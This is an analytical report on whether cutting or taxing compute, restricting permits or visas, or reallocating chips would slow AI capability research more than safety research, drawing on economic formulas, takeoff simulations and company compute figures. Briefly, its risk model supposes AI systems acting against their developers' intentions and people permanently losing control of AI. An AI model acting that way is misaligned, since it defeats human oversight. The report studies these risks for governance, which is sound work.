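Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far such labour could replace compute, using a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is labour, and both equal 1 today. ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed even with unlimited labour, because researchers end up waiting for experiments. That maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) × K. Studies of other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, so the maximum with today's compute is about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

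Forethought thinks ρ is probably closer to zero in AI research, between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a developer can run more experiments on the same chips. Another is that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, which leaves room for fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a very fast explosion, in which, within a year, better software alone has the same effect as 100,000 times more training compute.

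Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labour matters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. AI labour could not have that effect in a model where only compute drives algorithmic progress.

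Compute levers can still be useful. AI agents run on chips, so a developer that loses compute can run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. The maximum speed in the formula is also proportional to K, so even with unlimited AI labour, a developer with half the chips can go at most half as fast. Abundant AI labour could therefore greatly speed up AI research while making it more sensitive to a loss of compute.

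### Stopping growth and cutting the amount

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes both compute and labour. In the model, AI takes over more coding tasks as it becomes more capable, which lets a developer run experiments faster. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the developer learns from each one. Better algorithms then make the next generation of AI more capable, although new ideas get harder to find. The group warns that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

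One milestone in the model is full automation of coding, when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later one is superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. With the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, stopping the growth of research compute has these effects:

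| When compute growth stops | Full automation of coding | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 rather than 2029 lengthens the delay from about one year to nine. A developer that stops growing keeps the chips it has and loses only those it would have added, so the loss starts at zero and builds up. In the model, experiment compute otherwise grows about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030. By then, a developer that stopped in 2027 would have about a fifteenth of the experiment compute it would otherwise have had, while one that stopped in 2029 would have about half.

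By contrast, a cut in the amount of compute affects the developer immediately, but later growth makes up for it. Suppose a tax permanently leaves a developer with 20 percent less compute, while its compute still grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate that the research group Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. The developer would always have the compute it would otherwise have had 3.4 months earlier. In Whitfill's model, its milestones also slip by 3.4 months once algorithmic progress has adjusted. If the tax halved its compute, they would slip by 10.5 months.

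Forecast dates have moved earlier since the simulations in the table were run. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. If they are right, a stop at the start of 2027 would resemble the 2029 stop in the table and might cause a delay of a year or less. Measures that slow the growth of compute have less and less time to take effect.

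A deep cut in compute would still slow takeoff a lot. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a developer must use compute for training before it benefits from a new algorithm, partly to study policies that reduce compute. In the new version, cutting research compute tenfold makes takeoff about six times as long (with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8) as it would be if the developer's compute stayed frozen from the start of takeoff. The slowdown would be greater compared with a developer that keeps adding chips. Both versions of the model assume that managers cut experiments, AI research agents and training by the same proportion.

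Takeoff takes six times as long and not ten because software partly makes up for the lost chips. Right after the cut, capability grows at a tenth of its previous rate, since the developer can do only a tenth as much training. Algorithms slow down less than that, because research effort does not fall in full proportion to compute. The improved algorithms make each remaining unit of training more productive, so capability growth recovers until it matches the growth of software. Where the cut reduces research effort by a factor of m, the long-run slowdown is

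(m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)),

with β again describing how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas hardly get harder, the slowdown is just m. If they get harder very quickly, extra research achieves little and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. An m of 4.5 and a β of 0.6, for instance, give a slowdown of about six.

A tax or permit rule is unlikely to cut a leading developer's compute by 90 percent. Under the same assumptions, a 20 percent cut makes takeoff about 19 percent longer, adding a little over two months to a takeoff that would have lasted a year.

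### A fifth less compute or a fifth fewer staff

Before takeoff, when people still do much of the work, the effect of a modest cut in compute or staff depends on how strongly research effort responds to each. Under the model's assumptions, which draw on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold (an elasticity of about 0.4), while a hundred times as many coders only doubles it (an elasticity of about 0.15).

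If a developer loses 20 percent of its experiment compute, its research effort falls by about 8.5 percent, because 0.8^0.4 is about 0.915. If it loses 20 percent of its coding staff instead, research effort falls by only about 3 percent, because many of the experiments coders could set up would have to wait for chips anyway.

For a milestone 24 months away, as in the first section's example, losing the compute would cause a delay of about two months, and losing the coders about three and a half weeks. Both figures are on the high side because they are calculated as if all progress were algorithmic. If half of it came from growth in training compute that the cuts did not affect, the delays would be about half as long. The compute cut would favour safety research only if it slowed that research by less than 8.5 percent. For the staff cut, the threshold is about 3 percent, and a rule that also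 kept out safety researchers could easily slow safety research by more than that.

These elasticities will change as AI does more of the coding. In the model, even unlimited coding labour can raise research effort at most fifteenfold, and a developer depends more on experiments as it nears that limit. The elasticity for human coders then falls towards zero, while the elasticity for compute rises towards 0.65, at which point a 20 percent cut in compute lowers research effort by about 13 percent.

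A developer that lost its best researchers would slow down more than one that lost the same number of coders. In the model, research effort is proportional to average research taste, so a 10 percent fall in taste cuts effort by 10 percent. Taste also varies widely between people. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that a top researcher learns 4 times as much from an experiment as a median one, up from his earlier estimate of 3.7 times. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

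The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people are near the middle and a few are far above it, and it takes the average over all researchers. With a top researcher defined as one in a thousand and four times as good as the median, the loss of different groups can be compared:

| What the developer loses | Fall in research effort | Delay to a milestone 24 months away |
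|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of coders | 3 percent | 0.8 months |
| The best 5 percent of researchers | 7 percent | 1.8 months |
| 20 percent of experiment compute | 8.5 percent | 2.2 months |
| The best 20 percent of researchers | 18 percent | 5.4 months |

The average probably understates what the best researchers contribute, since they often decide what everyone else works on. But a visa rule selects people by nationality, not research taste, so it would cause losses this large only if many of the best researchers were foreign and could not work for the company from abroad. AI may also be catching up with human experts. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched their research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The more a developer can rely on AI for such judgments, the less it will be delayed when people leave.

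### How much compute new algorithms have needed

Surveys ask researchers to imagine having less compute, while *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how much past advances used. It lists 36 improvements to the main stage of training, all used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original publication. The inventors of the transformer trained every model in their paper on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations used almost no computing operations, though some of these still required many chips for a short test.

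A limit of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI research, would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would a limit on total operations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The paper concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This can be consistent with the survey, in which losing a fifth of experiment compute lowers research effort by 8.5 percent, because the paper measures only the size of successful, published experiments. It leaves out the failures, which may have used much more compute in total, and most of the later work to check that an idea still helps in a large model. A developer with fewer chips might be able to run any one of the 36 experiments and still take longer to find out which ideas are worth pursuing.

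The paper also covers only openly published models and excludes the later stages of training, where developers now make much of their progress. Researchers with less compute would probably shorten the delay by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

Innovations also need increasing amounts of compute. Among those that used a significant amount, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Frontier developers have many times that number, so an indirect measure would rarely prevent them from running any one experiment. But a tax could make new methods unaffordable for a university or start-up that rents a few hundred chips. Whether this would affect safety research more than capabilities research depends on how much of each such organisations do.

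### Waiting for larger clusters

Growth in compute would probably slow even without intervention. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI. A developer that needs less than $30 million worth of chips can rent them almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. An investment of around $3 billion usually requires a new data center, which takes one to two years. One of $10 billion to $30 billion may require its own power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, chipmakers must build new factories, which takes four to five years.

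If growth continued at its 2025 rate of 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Longer lead times would postpone this to about 2035. The estimate is uncertain because a determined company can build much faster. For example, xAI completed its Colossus data center in 122 days.

A given cut in compute causes a longer delay when growth is slower. Growth from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035 is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer needs about six and a half months to make up for a 20 percent loss, compared with 3.4 months at the earlier rate.

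Lead times also determine when a policy starts to work. A tax on the use of compute raises costs as soon as it comes into force. Refusing permits for new data centers mostly affects the compute available one to three years later, because builders finish the sites already under way. Compute recovers with the same lag after a moratorium ends. Measuring how long permit disputes have held up data centers would require project records.

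### Levers that lapse

A measure that slows AI progress for a few years may add no time when time is most valuable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones a "critical window". A six-month pause that ends before AI enters this window delays the window by six months but does not lengthen it.

A pause on large training runs could even shorten the window. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve during the pause, which creates an overhang. If capability is still rebounding when AI enters the window, researchers have less time there than they would have had without the pause.

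The equation for algorithmic progress in Whitfill's model produces a similar rebound. A temporary cut in experiment compute leaves algorithms worse than they would have been. Once compute returns to its old path, researchers can still find the easier ideas they missed, so A grows faster until it has caught up. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of such adjustments in months. In their model, a cut that developers fully reverse causes no permanent delay.

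Suppose the critical window is 24 months away and AI would normally take six months to pass through it. A lever slows capability research to 80 percent of its normal pace. The slowdown lasts until AI leaves the window in one case and ends after 15 months in the others. In the table, "rebound" means that research then runs at 110 percent of its normal pace for the next 15 months.

| Lever | AI enters the window | AI leaves the window | Time in the window |
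|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Lapses, no rebound | month 27 | month 33 | 6 months |
| Lapses, with rebound | month 25.9 | month 31.5 | 5.6 months |
| Lasts | month 30 | month 37.5 | 7.5 months |

If safety research keeps its normal pace, researchers do 5 percent more work in total by the time AI leaves the window in the rebound case than without a lever, a safety ratio of 1.05. But they do about 7 percent less work inside the window, so whether the lever helped depends on how much of their earlier work remains useful. With the lasting lever, they do 25 percent more work both overall and inside the window.

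How much AI development rebounds after a restriction or tax ends depends on what developers still have. They can speed up immediately after a pause on training, which leaves them with all their chips, or a tax on compute use, which leaves them with the chips they already own. After a restriction on power or permits, they lack data centers that take years to build, though they may make up some of the loss by filling the new sites with better chips than they could have bought earlier. Researchers who have settled in another country may not come back when visa rules relax.

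Calero notes that a long slowdown can also shrink the overhang. Chipmakers improve their products partly by making and selling a lot of them, so several years of weaker demand would slow hardware progress too. AI companies are also already short of compute. If they would still buy every available chip under a modest tax, few unused chips would accumulate, but the tax would cause little delay.

A lasting lever comes under more pressure as the overhang grows, because a company or country gains more by evading the restriction or getting it repealed. A fixed tax slows developers less as AI becomes more valuable. This relieves some of the pressure, but a government that wanted the same slowdown in the window would have to keep raising the rate.

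## Simulations that track safety research as well as capabilities

Gan's 2026 model, which he has used in four papers, tracks safety and capability research on the same timeline, so it can estimate a safety ratio. Unlike Jensen's race, it shows how much safety knowledge exists when each level of capability arrives. The model covers the takeoff period, which Gan assumes would last 18 months at full speed.

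### Danger per month and danger per step

A developer in the model divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, which get 50, 5 and 45 percent at full speed. Total compute doubles every six months, and

speed of capability research = φ × √(compute for capability research).

φ (phi) stands for how much the current model helps with research. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, so progress accelerates, and the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months.

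Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A month of research at the usual 5 percent share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Half of this learning needs no extra compute, because researchers can study models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share to 10 percent speeds up learning overall by only a fifth.

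The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI, and it has two sources:

danger per month = (danger of having the model + danger per step × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

One kind of danger builds up for as long as a model is in use, because each month gives it new chances to act against its developers' intentions. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. If a developer takes twice as long over the same advance and safety knowledge stays the same, the first danger doubles and the second is unchanged. A delay therefore makes people safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra months to outweigh the longer exposure.

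The inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them "for the sake of example". In the same example, the risk is about 40 percent if outside assessors rate each company's risk and the government limits it. Gan treated this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, then calculated how productive safety research must be for that pause to lower the risk to 40 percent. But the regime would also encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models and use safer designs, so he may have attributed too much of the reduction to safety research. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, slowing capability research would increase the danger in his main case.

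He also assumed that the two sources of danger contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability gain.

### Whose compute should pay for safety

Gan first asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. In his main case, a regulator is allowed to reduce the value customers get from AI during takeoff by up to 11.5 percent. If it takes compute from customers at a constant rate, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Capability research keeps its half of the compute, so capabilities are not delayed. Safety researchers learn about 36 percent more by the end of takeoff, which is a safety ratio of 1.36.

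Taking the compute early works better. Safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. The probability of catastrophe drops to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Early safety work protects for longer, and customers lose less when a given share of compute is taken early, because there is less compute and the models are weaker. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, this policy would reduce it to 14 percent.

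Capability research should contribute some of its compute when a delay would harm customers little. Slowing that research postpones better models, and it also postpones the day when the developer can stop the research and give its compute to customers. If customers could then use nearly all of the compute, raising their share to 95 percent, they would lose a lot by waiting, and taking compute from them during takeoff would do less harm. If their share stayed at 45 percent, they would lose much less by waiting. Capability research should contribute if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of the compute after takeoff.

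The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research started with more than 64 percent of compute, each percentage point taken from it would cause so little delay that capability research should give up as much compute as customers could use. Based on its accounts for early 2026, Anthropic may be above that level. At the 11.5 percent limit, though, whether to cut capability research as well hardly matters, because the best plan that did so lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

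### A fifth less compute

A tax or a chip shortage leaves the developer with less compute for everything, rather than moving compute from one use to another. Gan does not simulate this case. The calculations below are not his, but they use his equations.

Suppose a lever permanently removes 20 percent of a developer's compute at the start of takeoff, and managers keep the same split. The speed of capability research falls to √0.8, or 89 percent, of what it would have been on the same date with the same model. AI reaches the end of takeoff when this research adds up to a fixed total. The square root of compute doubles every 12 months, so the new length of takeoff, T, solves

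0.894 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1.

T is about 19.3 months, a delay of 1.3 months. Without compute growth, T would be 20.1 months. As in Whitfill's model, growth limits the delay, because the developer's compute stays only 1.9 months behind.

This result does not depend much on the assumption that the elasticity is one half. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times as fast, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7. With that figure, T is 19.5 months.

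Most of the delay also comes too early. AI reaches the halfway point in capability about five weeks late, but the second half, which carries most of the danger, takes only about four days longer. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of rules that fix capability research's share of compute, because most of the delay they cause comes while AI is still relatively weak.

Whether researchers get more safety work done in those 1.3 months depends on an assumption about compute. In Gan's main model, safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not the amount, so 5 percent of a smaller pool produces learning as fast as 5 percent of a larger one. Safety research therefore keeps its full pace throughout the extra time, for a safety ratio of 19.3 ÷ 18, or 1.07.

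That may be reasonable for work that depends mainly on people thinking, but an alignment team that trains models for its experiments will get less done with fewer chips. If safety learning instead depended on compute with the same elasticity as capability research, the ratio would be exactly 1. Each month's safety work would then be a fixed multiple of that month's capability work, before counting the help that AI gives. The milestone requires a fixed total of capability work, so the total of safety work would be fixed too. The lever would change only when researchers finished both. This holds for a cut of any size, temporary or permanent, as long as managers keep the same split. It also holds if better models make safety research more productive.

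More generally, when both kinds of research have the same elasticity and each keeps a constant share of compute,

safety ratio = (R with the lever ÷ R without it)^elasticity,

where R is safety compute divided by capability compute. Under these assumptions, a lever can raise the ratio only by changing how managers divide what is left.

Gan considers an intermediate case in which half of safety learning at the start of takeoff needs no compute and the rest depends on how much compute is available. The table compares all three assumptions for a 20 percent cut and for a lever that stops compute growth when takeoff begins. The second lever is much stronger and lengthens takeoff to 31.7 months.

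| What safety learning depends on | 20 percent cut: safety ratio | 20 percent cut: risk | No growth: safety ratio | No growth: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 1.07 | 72 percent | 1.76 | 63 percent |
| Partly on the amount | 1.03 | 74 percent | 1.27 | 79 percent |
| Entirely on the amount | 1 | 76 percent | 1 | 91 percent |

The risk without a lever is 75 percent in every row. In the bottom row, the delay increases the risk because people spend longer with dangerous models and researchers know no more about controlling them. In the middle row, stopping growth also increases the risk, even though researchers complete 27 percent more safety work. A safety ratio above 1 therefore doesn't always mean that a lever reduces the risk.

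These increases come entirely from danger that accrues per month. If all the danger came from steps, the bottom row would show 75 percent for both levers. The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, which makes delay look much worse than it would if highly capable AI stayed dangerous afterwards.

Stopping growth at least adds time when it is most useful, stretching the second half of the capability gain from three months to about 7.6. But permits or chip controls would not stop growth that abruptly, because of lead times.

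These figures assume that managers spread the loss of compute evenly, but they may not. If they take the whole 20 percent from the compute that serves customers, research continues as before and the lever causes no delay. If they protect customers and cut capability and safety research by the same proportion, takeoff lasts 20.6 months. If they also protect safety research, capability research loses two fifths of its compute and takeoff lasts 21 months. The safety ratio is then about 1.29, even if safety learning depends entirely on the amount of compute.

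### Moving the compute directly

A government could require that last kind of choice. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every computing job, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Companies would then move compute from capability research to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to put stronger rules in place.

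In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from the start of takeoff causes a 7.4-month delay if that research would otherwise have had half. An indirect lever would have to remove 70 percent of the developer's compute to cause the same delay, assuming managers kept their usual split between uses. Customers would also lose 70 percent of their compute, whereas under the limit they could get more than before.

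Reallocation also does much more for the safety ratio. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. If all of that other research counts as safety work and both kinds have an elasticity of one half, the ratio is about 3. But the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define capability research precisely, and a company under a strict limit would have a strong incentive to classify capability experiments as other research.

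*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a more extreme plan. A developer spends the first year of takeoff on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can match its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety research. The risk falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main case, but customers get nothing until takeoff ends. The plan works because compute keeps growing during the wait, so a lever that stopped this growth would remove the extra compute the plan depends on.

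### Competitors that do not slow down

So far the model has had a single developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds two competitors. Each developer decides how much compute to put into capability research. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all three.

In the paper's simulation, racing laboratories finish takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that set the same research share for every laboratory and maximised their joint payoff would extend takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk from 75 to 6 percent. It would almost stop capability research. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces danger about 33 times as much as the common rule would require. Most of this difference comes from the prize. The paper sets the strength of the competition so that racing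 laboratories put half their compute into capability research, and does not predict this from data.

If one laboratory slows as much as the common rule would require, its competitors cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop only 27 percent as large as the rule would achieve. A tax in one state or a lawsuit against one company could have the same problem.

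Competition can also undo part of a gain in safety. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the pace did not change, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the laboratories respond by putting 61 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. When each must spend a quarter of its compute on safety, they similarly raise capability research to 75 percent by taking compute from customers, and the risk is 54 percent. Racing laboratories might react to a compute tax in the same way. After a 20 percent cut in compute, a laboratory could keep its capability research at its previous level by raising the share it devotes to it from 50 to 62.5 percent.

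In the simulations, takeoff is also shorter and the risk higher when more laboratories compete. With two laboratories instead of three, takeoff lasts 27.7 months and the risk is 53 percent, while with four it lasts 14.6 months and the risk is 81 percent. A measure that drove one of three laboratories out of business could therefore cause far more delay than its effect on the others' compute would alone. This assumes that the survivors would not acquire the failed laboratory's chips, but they probably would.

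*Agreements Have a Clock* replaces the domestic competitor with a foreign one that is six months behind and not subject to any restraint. If the leader halted completely, this follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Slowing the leader therefore also slows the follower somewhat. The leader would stay ahead after a 20 percent compute cut, since it could keep its lead with less than 1 percent of its compute in capability research.

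A foreign competitor also changes which delays are worth having. If the following country races, the simulated risk of either country causing a catastrophe is 80 percent. A ceiling on monthly risk in the leading country raises this to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late in takeoff and the follower catches up while both have very dangerous systems. Fixing compute shares at 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety lowers it to 41 percent. Compute cuts mostly cause delay early in takeoff, which is therefore less of a drawback when a foreign competitor ignores the restraint.

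Restricting the follower's chips gives the leader a little more time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. In the simpler version of the same equations, export controls that removed a fifth of the follower's compute would add about three weeks. The extra time improves the leader's safety only if the leader uses it to slow down.

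Chip and power restrictions might be more useful for sustaining an agreement between the two countries. Compute keeps growing during a joint pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed research could overtake the other. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. The other country then has less time to discover the breach, so it must spend more on monitoring. In the paper's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, that point would come after 10.9 months. Restrictions that slowed the growth of compute in both countries should delay it.

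## What capability research and safety research each depend on

Gan's simulations assume that safety research gets 5 percent of a developer's compute and that half of its findings need no extra compute. Company figures now provide some support for the first assumption. The second is still a guess, and the safety ratio depends heavily on it.

### How companies divide their compute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its own research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and one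 week may not be typical. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the total effort.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute only. Gan takes figures for all compute from the registration statement that Anthropic filed before its planned stock market listing. At most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took 70 percent of all compute, safety research got about 4 percent of the total. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026,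 so 4 percent would still be about $400 million.

| Company and period | Research share of compute spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60 percent | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Unknown, but at least 73 percent went to uses other than paying customers | Company accounts |

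Epoch AI made the estimates that are based on press reports. For Anthropic in 2025, it counted a reported $4.1 billion for training models as research compute. It calculated that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, based on a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. This roughly agrees with the registration statement.

Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on everything else in 2025, including all its staff, so compute made up at least 59 percent of its research costs. Economists sometimes use an input's share of costs as a first guess at its elasticity, and 0.59 is within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 used in the simulations. This guess is good only if the company has balanced its spending well and doubling every input would double its output.

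Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, used most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI suggests that frontier companies use a lot of compute for experiments because they have many plausible directions to explore. A developer that loses some compute can drop its least promising experiments first, which limits the setback to capability research.

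OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, but its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Its new Superalignment team lasted less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team's total compute never came close to 20 percent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, but this figure is second-hand.

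OpenAI later replied that it had meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. Outsiders can't check that without figures covering all of its safety work. One person told Fortune, as Quartz reported, that OpenAI had never settled whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. The pledge may have included chips on order, which would make the share larger. Even so, a government that wanted to protect safety research would do better to reserve a percentage of current compute than a fixed quantity.

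### What companies cut when chips are scarce

Nobody has measured what AI companies cut first when compute is short. The closest thing to direct evidence is the refused requests at OpenAI, but these involve one team at one company and are known mostly through anonymous sources.

Judging by its accounts, Anthropic responded differently. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, which made up about half of its compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. Its margin fell, but it kept growing. A company that does this would probably also pay a modest compute tax, so the tax would cause little delay.

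Anthropic also seems to limit computing for customers before it limits computing for research. It calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. Gan infers that it sells less computing than customers would buy in order to keep some for research. Anthropic has a strong reason to use what it keeps for capability research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the registration statement to mean that the company's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

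None of this shows what happens to safety research. Because it is so small, though, managers could protect it at very little cost to capability research, or cut it for very little gain. Suppose a developer splits its research compute 94 to 6, as Anthropic did in July, and loses a fifth of the total. With an elasticity of one half for both kinds of research and a milestone 24 months away, the results are:

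| Safety research's compute | Delay to the milestone | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | 3.0 months | 1.13 |
| Loses a fifth | 2.8 months | 1 |
| Loses half | 2.5 months | 0.78 |

Fully protecting safety research from the cut would delay the milestone about a week longer than an even cut would. Halving safety's compute would bring the milestone forward by only nine or ten days, but researchers would have done 22 percent less safety work by then. A manager in a close race might accept that loss to reach the milestone sooner.

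No general rule requires AI companies to reserve compute for safety research. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but the accord sets no minimum amount of compute for safety research. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

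Regular disclosures would at least show what companies do in a shortage, provided the companies agreed on what to count. Larsen and Dean would classify any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under that definition, some of Anthropic's 6 percent might count as capability research. They also list classifiers, which detect misuse, separately from research. In their example, classifiers use 4 percent of compute, as much as all research that does not improve capabilities. A safety budget that includes classifiers could therefore grow without any increase in research.

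### Compute outside the companies

Universities and nonprofit groups have far less compute. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at three or lower out of five, and only a tenth had access to H100s. The survey covered machine learning in general, and there seems to be no similar survey of safety groups.

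These groups compete for chips with much richer buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so if the supply shrank, a leading developer could make up its loss by outbidding others. A university with a fixed grant would have to buy less. If frontier companies paid the higher price and carried on as before, the lever would reduce outside safety research without causing any delay, giving a safety ratio below 1. Exempting or subsidizing academic and nonprofit users would avoid this fairly cheaply, because they use so little compute.

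### Researchers and AI agents

Estimates of the two workforces are rough. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide and 100,000 people working on capabilities. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed organisations and estimated the staff of each, arriving at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in governance and other non-technical work.

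Most machine-learning researchers never work on a frontier model, so the 100,000 figure is a poor guide to who would be affected by a measure aimed at frontier AI. It would be better to compare the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers at the leading developers, but the companies don't publish that breakdown.

Safety teams are so small that a few departures matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had reduced the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI from about 30 to about 16. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team. Both went to Anthropic, so their departures reduced safety research at OpenAI more than they reduced it overall. A researcher who has to leave the country may also continue safety work elsewhere, but perhaps without access to the same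 models.

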